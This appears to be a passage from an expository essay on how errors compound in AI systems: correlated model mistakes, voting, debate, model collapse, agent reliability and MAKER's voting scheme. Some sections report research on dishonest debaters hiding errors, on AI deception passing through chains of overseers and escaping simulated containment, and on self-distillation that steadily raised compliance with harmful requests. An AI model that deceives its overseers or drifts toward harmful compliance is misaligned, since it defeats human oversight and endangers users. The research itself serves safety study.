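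Chen also proves that knowing the correlations between pairs of models is not enough to determine how often three or more fail together. Imagine three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. They might all be wrong on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest, each model equally often. The majority is then wrong 25% of the time. Or they might all be right on a quarter of the questions, with exactly two wrong on each of the rest, each pair equally often. The majority is then wrong 75% of the time. Anyone relying on a vote therefore needs to measure how often the whole group fails.

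### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In the second, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

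Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even after allowing for shared developers and, where known, shared designs. In the 71-model collection, two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed in their mistakes about 13 percentage points more often than two average ones. Having the same developer added only about two points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. Their measure adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

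This trend is a problem for amplification, which is supposed to produce ever more capable models. But it may partly reflect which questions strong models still get wrong. These probably include more questions with a tempting wrong answer, and some where the answer key is mistaken. When the key is mistaken, the models only appear to share an error because their correct answer is marked wrong.

Chen's measurements include more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. In a test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, all failed on five, or 7.9%. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. But when Chen removed the answer options from questions in the same science benchmark, every model failed on 10 of 79. With many models and only a few options, at least one model will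 often guess correctly. This makes the share of questions that every model fails look smaller, but voting still can't identify the lucky guess.

A majority vote can also be wrong on many questions that some of the models answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

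Using different models helps, though often less than one might hope. In Chen's comparison of equally accurate sources, votes among three different models beat votes among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Varying the instructions to one model may not be enough. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts at competition mathematics with an error correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent votes. Assigning the attempts different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, did not fix this.

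Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose which models vote. They used a file compressor to measure how differently 38 models put together their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They then formed the most varied groups of five and tested them on ten families of benchmarks. Majority votes in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable groups.

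A study of 15 models from five families helps explain why the gains are small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they do so with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term remains even if the correlation falls to zero. In one of their tests, which read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the same activity another way, this rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate partner can therefore matter more than choosing one from another family.

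### Witnesses who have already conferred

Laplace knew that agreement means less if the witnesses have conferred. When all the witnesses rely on one eyewitness, as in Prevost and Lhuilier's calculation, the value of q for their vote is the eyewitness's error rate.

Models can share errors even when they vote separately, because they learned from similar texts and training methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On Kohli's sentence task and two similar ones, the effective number of voters was between 4.0 and 5.8 for people, but only 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

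Shared mistakes can at least reveal a common source, and editors of manuscripts use them for this purpose. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the models.

Cross-examination can also expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and a checker can see this without knowing the right answer. The check caught 30% to 78% of the cases in which two models' written answers both accepted a false claim. It missed those where a model accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one, just as questioning may fail against witnesses who have rehearsed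 a consistent lie.

### Arguments whose errors nobody can locate

Splitting a question into parts should help with shared errors, because copies that all misjudge a large question may judge its parts correctly. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious obstacle to this, the obfuscated arguments problem. They had been testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, using people in place of the AI systems. Each side can challenge a step in the other's argument, and the debate narrows this way until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

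Factoring provides an example. Suppose N is the product of two different primes, each hundreds of digits long. Quick tests can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime because it has no factor between 2 and its square root, then divides this range into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. The honest debater does not know which one is false, and the dishonest debater doesn't need to know either. If the honest debater guesses a part, and each chosen part is split into ten again, the chance that six guesses in a row all pick the part containing the factor is one in a million. Almost every path ends in a true claim that any judge would accept.

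In this case the honest debater could explain the quick test to the judge. But a question about economics or engineering may have no such shortcut, and a debater might have good reason to distrust a conclusion without being able to find the faulty step. More judges would not help, because they would all see the same seemingly sound steps.

The judge also has no obvious rule to follow. If the judge accepts long arguments unless someone finds the error, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge rejects an argument whenever an opponent claims it contains an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat every long argument, even correct ones. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate. By the product rule, a person can be nearly sure of each subanswer even when the combined answer is probably wrong.

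### Estimating instead of locating

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to say which one is false. The prover must then show that some estimate is wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

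Suppose a dishonest prover offers a hundred subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give each a 99% probability of being true. If the prover challenged one of these estimates as too low, it would usually gain a little and occasionally lose a lot, and would only break even on average because it doesn't know which subclaim is false. If the conclusion needs all hundred subclaims, these estimates leave it unproven, even though nobody has found the error.

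The same estimates could defeat an honest prover whose hundred subclaims are all true. Each estimate is only one percentage point too low, so there is no large mistake to expose, but together they reduce the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assume that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

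An argument is not stable if it depends on every one of a hundred steps, but it is much closer to stable if it rests on three separate lines of evidence, any two of which would be enough. If the lines fail independently, lowering confidence in each from certainty to 99% lowers confidence in the conclusion only to 99.97%. This applies von Neumann's majority vote within a single argument, and like that vote, it offers little protection if all three lines depend on one mistaken source. It is still unknown whether most hard questions have stable arguments.

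## Errors carried from one round of training to the next

A mistake in the training data can worsen the next model's answers to a whole class of questions, whereas repeating a false report doesn't make a person worse at hearing the next one. Most of the evidence about how errors pass from one model to the next comes from experiments that repeat training without amplification.

### The 2018 experiments

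Christiano and colleagues tested the whole loop on five tasks that a computer can solve exactly, so they could check every answer. A fixed program, instead of a person, split each question into subquestions one level down.

| Task | How the program splits a question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation many times | Apply it half as many times, then do the same again | 7,000 |
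| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up its definition, then find the values it depends on | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern with wildcards | Set one wildcard to 0, then to 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a point | Find a point on the way to the label, and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

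The simplest questions, such as where a single application of the permutation sends an item, always received the correct answer.

Training and amplification ran at the same time, with no pause between rounds. While the program split questions into parts for the current model, a second model learned to imitate the program from a record of its decisions. This imitator then split far more questions than the program did. The current model answered the parts and was trained on the combined answers.

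The resulting models learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while the program never made more than 24,000 calls.

Many of the training answers were wrong, especially at the start, when the model answered subquestions at random. Christiano and colleagues limited the effect of these errors in several ways. When subanswers were inconsistent, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer. For distances, it compared two candidates for the first step, rejected any that the network did not link to the starting point, and kept the better one. A running average of the model's recent versions answered the subquestions, which seemed to make training more stable.

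They also discarded each answer after about ten uses and computed new ones, which probably did the most to stop errors from building up. As the model improved on easy questions, its new answers to harder questions improved too, so they could correct early mistakes. A scheme that finishes one model, freezes it and builds the next on top of it could not correct mistakes this way.

The experiments could not show whether people can split real questions in this way, and no long run of the original scheme with people and open-ended questions seems to have been published. Researchers have tried parts of it on larger models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes loops such as STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning and trains on the attempts that reach the right answer. Such loops work best when answers are easy to check, whereas amplification is meant for questions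 that nobody can easily check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists related work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *SAGE-32B* (2026) calls its training method "Distillation and Amplification", but the examples come from a separate teacher model.

### Two sources of copying error

A new model may copy the amplified system imperfectly on familiar kinds of question, and it may also receive questions unlike any in its training. Christiano and colleagues noted that the training questions must cover every subquestion the system will generate, as well as the questions people care about. They could choose a suitable mix of questions for their five tasks, but the designer of a realistic system would have to construct one.

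Even a few unfamiliar questions can use up most of the tolerance for error. Suppose the new model miscopies 0.1% of answers to familiar questions and 20% of answers to unfamiliar ones. If 2% of questions are unfamiliar, the total distillation error is about 0.5%. If 5% are unfamiliar, it is about 1.1%, which exceeds the 0.83% that the ten-call scheme could tolerate with a vote on every call. Votes are also less likely to correct errors on unfamiliar questions, because every copy has the same gap in its training.

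### Which errors average out

Training can also remove errors, but not those that all the examples share. Suppose a model learns to estimate maintenance costs from 100 similar examples, each with a random error of about 10%, and all of them are also 2% too low. If the model learns their average, the random error falls to about 1%, but the estimate is still 2% too low. Adding more examples with the same 2% error would not correct it.

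This benefit depends on how the model chooses among possible answers. If 10% of training answers to a common question are wrong, a model that gives answers in the same proportions will also be wrong about 10% of the time, while a model that always gives the most likely answer can be right every time.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how errors cancel when models learn mathematics from their own majority votes. Each training step adds up corrections from a batch of questions. Corrections from 100 wrong labels that push in unrelated directions add up to about as much as ten that push in the same direction. If each label is wrong at random with probability ε, the expected correction keeps its direction but shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, the same factor that weakens a yes-or-no report at each teller.

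In one test by Wilson and colleagues, reversing 30% of the labels at random left the direction of training intact, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it. On five models with up to eight billion parameters, corrections from majority votes pointed in the same direction as corrections from the right answers, as far as they could measure. Training on the right answers still gave a better final result, so the two methods were not equivalent over a whole run despite their agreement at each step.

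*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority can grow over many steps, because training rewards the winning answer and so makes it more common in the next vote. Wrong majorities were much more frequent on harder questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that taking the majority labels from a fixed earlier model kept training stable, with similar performance. But a fixed model's labels never improve, and amplification needs better answers to learn from in each round.

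Repeated training can also weaken what a model has correctly learned. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses a linear model that learns once from noisy data and then repeatedly from its own predictions on new inputs. Random error shrinks with each round, but systematic error grows because the model learns a slightly weaker version of the true pattern each time.

The table applies their formulas to a case with twice as many unknowns as examples. The true effect has size 1, the noise has variance 4, and the inputs vary 25 times as much in the direction that matters as in any other.

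| Round | Systematic error | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 |

Total error falls from about 4.1 to 1.1 by the third round, then rises to 3.1 by the tenth. Someone who saw only the first three rounds might reasonably expect further rounds to help.

### Model collapse and keeping the originals

Averaging offers little protection for rare cases because it needs many similar examples. If one example in 1,000 is of a rare kind and each round uses 1,000 random examples, a round has a 37% chance of including none of that kind. A model that learns only from those examples may then never produce it again. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed that even with perfect learning, this process eventually leaves only one kind of output.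 They called the wider degeneration "model collapse" and attributed it to this loss of rare examples, to models that cannot represent the data exactly, and to training procedures that fit it imperfectly.

Their main experiment used a language model with 125 million parameters and a collection of Wikipedia text. Each model wrote a replacement for the whole collection, and the next model trained on it. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 34 for the model trained on real text and rose by 20 to 28 points when later models saw none of the original. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

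Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data is usually added to old data instead of replacing it. They trained a series of small language models from scratch, the first on children's stories and later ones partly or entirely on stories written by earlier models. Error rose from round to round when each new set of stories replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and every later set.

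Their analysis of a linear model explains the difference. Let c be the error after the first round. If each round replaces the data, it adds fresh noise of the same size, so the error after n rounds is nc. If the data accumulates, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total is then

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

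which never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. After 100 rounds, the error is 100c with replacement and 1.63c with accumulation. Having more data does not account for all of this. If each round replaces everything with a larger set made by the latest model, the error after 100 rounds is about 5.2c and continues to grow.

With accumulation, each model trains on the original data and the output of every earlier model, much as if each scribe had the original manuscript and every later copy. Accumulation worked less well for images of faces, where error still rose, though slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that the final model can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

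This remedy applies only partly to amplification. Designers can keep human answers to simple questions and records of how people broke down harder ones. But there are no original answers to the hardest questions, and old answers from weaker systems may contain the mistakes that later rounds should correct. For tasks that start from a document, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) suggests keeping the source passage in the training data. In its experiments, models that repeatedly trained on their own rewrites of passages got worse as the rewrites became shorter.

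Newer models also degrade without real data. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models for five generations on only their own text, and trained matching models on the same amount of real text. By the end, Pythia-160M's perplexity was 2.13 times that of its matching model, and the larger Gemma-2-2B's was 1.46 times. The matching models had just as much extra training, so the difference in text caused the gap.

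### When a trait grows and when it only persists

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a particular fault grows stronger from one round of training to the next, which is different from a general loss of quality. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, misanthropy and general misalignment, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output.

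In Roe and colleagues' supervised training, every cycle restarted from the same initial model, so the trait could pass on only through the text. The trait usually faded or stayed level, in some runs for 20 cycles. They counted a trait as growing if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 from the fourth cycle onward, which happened in only 12 of 270 runs that trained on documents. In the chat experiments, a slight change could reverse the result. With 24 starting examples, superstitious optimism grew until the replies were mostly lucky emojis, but with 26 it almost vanished.

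Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one set of replies over another. The favoured replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training continued from the latest model, so every cycle pushed the model further in the same direction. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly prevented the traits from growing. The tests used small datasets and only 12 questions per trait, so they are weak evidence about training at the scale leading laboratories use.

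*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a more worrying case of continued training. A model learned to answer as it would have if the prompt had included a short, harmless cue, then became the teacher for the next step. The models initially refused the harmful requests used in training, but they gradually came to comply with many other harmful requests. In one 14-billion-parameter model, compliance on a safety benchmark rose from 31% to 97%. The effect was stronger in larger models. The researchers suspect that the cue slightly shifts the first few words of a reply and that repeated training enlarges the shift, but they have not established the cause.

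These results can be reconciled if buildup depends on whether each round adds a new push in the same direction. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, supervised training copied a trait, whereas preference training added a new push each round, as did Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cue. Restarting from a common model would remove pushes stored in the model, but not mistakes in the training answers.

Errors grow during amplification even if copying doesn't enlarge them, because combining subanswers multiplies the inherited errors before the next model learns from the combined answers.

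Repeated training may also make copies of a model more alike, which would make a vote among them a weaker check on errors. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model for five rounds on all of its own programs, right or wrong. Its success rate on a single try rose from 37.9% to 41.5%. But in 64 tries per task, the average number of structurally different correct programs fell from 12.8 to 8.5, and the share of tasks with at least one correct program fell from 72.0% to 70.4%.

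Checking answers before training can help. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), training on unfiltered answers made the model Qwen3-4B worse at coding, while training on answers that passed the model's own checks raised its scores by up to 4.2 and 6.7 points on two versions of a coding benchmark. But a checker can introduce its own systematic error. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a checker based on only a narrow range of data removes the variety that repeated training needs, and so contributes to model collapse.

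### Each system overseeing a stronger one

A new model might also try to defeat the system that supervises it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats this as a contest between an overseer and a stronger opponent. Each has an Elo score for the contest, which depends on its general ability. An overseer with score G beats an opponent with score H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

In a chain, each system that passes oversight becomes the next overseer. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps creates more places to fail, but it also makes each step easier for the overseer.

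Suppose an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and the final system is 800 points more able than the first overseer. If skill in the contest rises point for point with general ability, the formula gives these results.

| Steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 83% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 88% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 85% |
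| 20 | 98.8% | 78% |

Five steps are best here. If the gap doubles to 1,600 points, even the best number of steps succeeds only 78% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, extra steps lower the success rate. For a gap of 400 points, it falls from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

The measured advantages were mostly too small for such high rates. Scores fitted to four games between language models gave estimated success rates for overseeing a final system 400 points stronger than the first overseer. With the best chain, the rate was 13.5% for finding a hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code, 9.4% for containing an AI in a simulated escape, and 51.7% for judging debates, where guessing would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened, approaching 50% in debate.

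In this model, a step fails when the overseer approves a system it should have stopped, rather than through a copying error. That system then judges the next one. The experiments tested single steps between models instructed to play opposing roles, and the estimates assume that the steps are independent. In a real chain, a deception that works on one overseer might also work on later ones, particularly if they learned from the same answers.

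## Voting and checking at every step in long model runs

Errors can also build up within a single run, without any retraining. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task over many steps, may take hundreds of actions before anyone sees a result. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with the length of its task, as the product rule predicts.

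### Do agents have a half-life?

The data came from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks. It then estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord interpreted this horizon as a half-life. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

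A constant failure rate also implies that an agent's 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts models' 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons, so the prediction is a rough fit at best. It fits people much worse. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so at a constant failure rate they would succeed 0.4% of the time at 12 hours, after eight half-lives. (The essay gives 6.25%, apparently by a slip.) They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the average might mix people of different ability.

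In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. A reanalysis of METR's data persuaded him. It allowed the risk to change over the course of a task, and the fitted risk declined for every model.

But fits of this kind can't establish whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curves. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and half carry 10%. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed nearly all the 10% tasks, so the average risk among tasks still in progress is about 1.5%, even though the risk for each task hasn't changed.

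Tasks do seem to differ this much. METR runs each task six times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and fails every time on another third. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

The half-life model also holds only if the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments on two open models. Each time, asking for twice as many steps made the model less accurate on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to cause the largest part of the drop. The per-step error rate can therefore depend on how much other work surrounds the step, in which case doubling a task's length reduces the chance of success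 to less than the square of the original.

The 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Horizons for high reliability are much less certain. Ord points out that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty.

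### Models misled by their own mistakes

An agent may fail because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the second kind of failure. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Qwen3-32B did best among the models that answered without writing out any reasoning, but its chance of having answered every turn correctly fell below 50% within 15 turns.

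Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history with a chosen share of errors. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they did worse as the share of errors rose. Using a larger model did not reduce this effect. This is probably because the models learn to continue a text the way it began, so they tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

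This effect can't lower the chance of a flawless run, since it starts only after the first error. It matters for tasks in which later steps could correct earlier errors, because it makes the model less accurate at those later steps.

Models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting old answers from the history also helped models without this training. Telling those models to verify their own work helped only partly.

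Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, whereas R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If a single error makes the total wrong, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues stress that small gains in accuracy matter a lot at this level. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time from 69 to 693.

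### A million steps without an error

An error rate of even one in 10,000 steps would ruin a run of a million steps. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues completed a run of that length by correcting errors at every step. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models that tried to write out a whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, and almost always failed with more.

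In MAKER, a system by Meyerson and colleagues, each model call makes one move. The call receives the rule for choosing a move, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It receives none of the earlier calls' reasoning, so confused reasoning at step 500 cannot mislead the model at step 501.

Several calls attempt each step, and the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To see how reliable this is, suppose a call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. (Wrong answers that differ from one another would split their votes and do less harm.) Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap all the right and wrong votes. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones,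 so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Every possible vote has such a mirror image, and so the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

This is Prevost and Lhuilier's corrected value for k witnesses who all agree. Only the lead counts, so ten votes to seven is as good as three to nil. A run of s steps succeeds if every vote does, which has probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

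The table applies this to 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead required (k) | Error rate per call 0.1% | Error rate per call 1% | Error rate per call 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 35% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | almost 0 |
| 4 | almost 100% | 98.9% | almost 0 |
| 6 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 14% |
| 8 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98% |

With a 1% error rate, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so a run can be about 99 times as long with the same overall reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the run's length, as the size of von Neumann's bundles of wires did.

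Requiring a three-vote lead is also much more efficient than taking a majority of three. At a 1% error rate, a majority of three would get about 310 of the million steps wrong, while a three-vote lead would get about one wrong, using an average of 3.06 calls per step. The first three calls usually agree, and the system makes extra calls only on steps where they don't.

The calculation changes if each call handles many steps, because two calls then agree only if their whole lists of moves match. If each move is right with probability p, a list of m moves is entirely right with probability pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost of the run is proportional to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With a 1% error rate, lists of ten moves cost about 10% more than single moves, lists of 100 cost 2.7 times as much, and lists of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much. Even this formula favours long lists, because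 it allows for only one wrong list competing with the right one.

Before the full run, they estimated several models' error rates on a random sample of steps. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini erred less often but would have made the run more expensive. gpt-4.1-mini needed a lead of three votes for a 95% chance of success. All 1,048,575 moves in the full run were correct.

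### When wrong votes collide

The formula assumes that separate calls err independently. Meyerson and colleagues first tested this by running the model twice on each of 10,000 random steps, and found no step on which both calls were wrong. But this test could easily miss correlated errors. If one call in 1,000 errs, each pass contains about ten errors. Even if each of those had a one-in-ten chance of recurring on the second pass, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no overlap.

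The full run was a better test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. When the researchers counted every answer they could make sense of, they found many more of these double errors. The system avoided some of them by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. About 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they clustered on the same steps, where they could win a vote.

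Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In some calls, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk when it was really disk 2, and moved disk 13 there instead. Luckily, these calls disagreed about the resulting position, with one version putting disk 13 at the start of the list and another at the end. A vote covers both the move and the resulting position, so these calls split their votes between two wrong answers. They would have been harder to beat if they had also agreed on the position.

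If each step had a one-in-a-million chance that a wrong answer would be more popular than the right one, about 65% of runs would fail, no matter how large a lead the system required.

The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the plan, and the rule allowed exactly one move at each step, so ordinary software could count matching answers. A choice between two transit designs would have no supplied plan and no rule that allows only one answer.

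Their smaller test on multiplication comes closer to amplification because the model had to find the plan itself, though each problem still had a single right answer. The model proposed ways to split each problem in two, and further calls voted on the proposals. The system repeated this on each part, then combined the results, with voting at that stage too. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

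### Checking instead of voting

No cleverer way of counting votes can avoid the logarithm in general. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove this with tasks of n steps in which a mistake leaves no later trace and the agent can't go back. Let γ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one, and let δ be the acceptable chance that the whole run fails. If γ is at most ½ and δ at most ¼, any method that only samples answers at each step and chooses among them needs an average of at least

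(n / 4γ²) × ln(n / 8δ)

calls. For 1,000 steps, with the right answer at 60%, the wrong one at 40% and a 10% chance of failure, that is about 44,600 calls, or 45 per step.

A perfect verifier removes the logarithm. The agent retries each step until the verifier accepts an answer, and no wrong answer ever gets through. If one check costs as much as c model calls, the average cost is

n(1 + c) / (1 − ε).

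In the same example, if a check takes as much compute as a call, this comes to 3,333. The compute per step no longer depends on the length of the run, because each check shows immediately whether the agent has made a mistake.

Real verifiers err too. Suppose one accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability r, and the agent accepts an answer only if it passes t independent checks. Zhao and colleagues show that an accepted answer is wrong with probability

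q = εaᵗ / (εaᵗ + (1 − ε)(1 − r)ᵗ).

Each check that a step passes multiplies its odds of being wrong by a/(1 − r), where a is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong step and r is the chance that it rejects a correct one. This is Aksu's rule, stated for the odds of an error. If each of n steps has a probability q of still being wrong after checking, the whole run is right with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The table assumes an error rate of 5% and a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong steps and rejects 20% of correct ones.

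| Checks per answer | Error per accepted step | Calls and checks per step | 16 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 44% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 2.6 | 81% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 4.9 | 95% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 12.8 | 99.7% | 81% |

A mediocre verifier is good enough for a short run, and four passes of it are nearly good enough for a long one, provided the passes are independent. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) shows that if a check gives its usual verdict at least two thirds of the time, the majority of N independent repetitions differs from that verdict with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 83 repetitions keep this probability below 1%. Repetition does not correct the usual verdict if it is wrong. Lu also notes that the result does not cover judges whose errors are correlated.

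### How often to check

An agent can instead check every k steps and, if something is wrong, go back to the last point that passed. A segment of k steps is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the agent needs 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ attempts on average, each costing k calls and one check. There are n/k segments, which gives a total cost of

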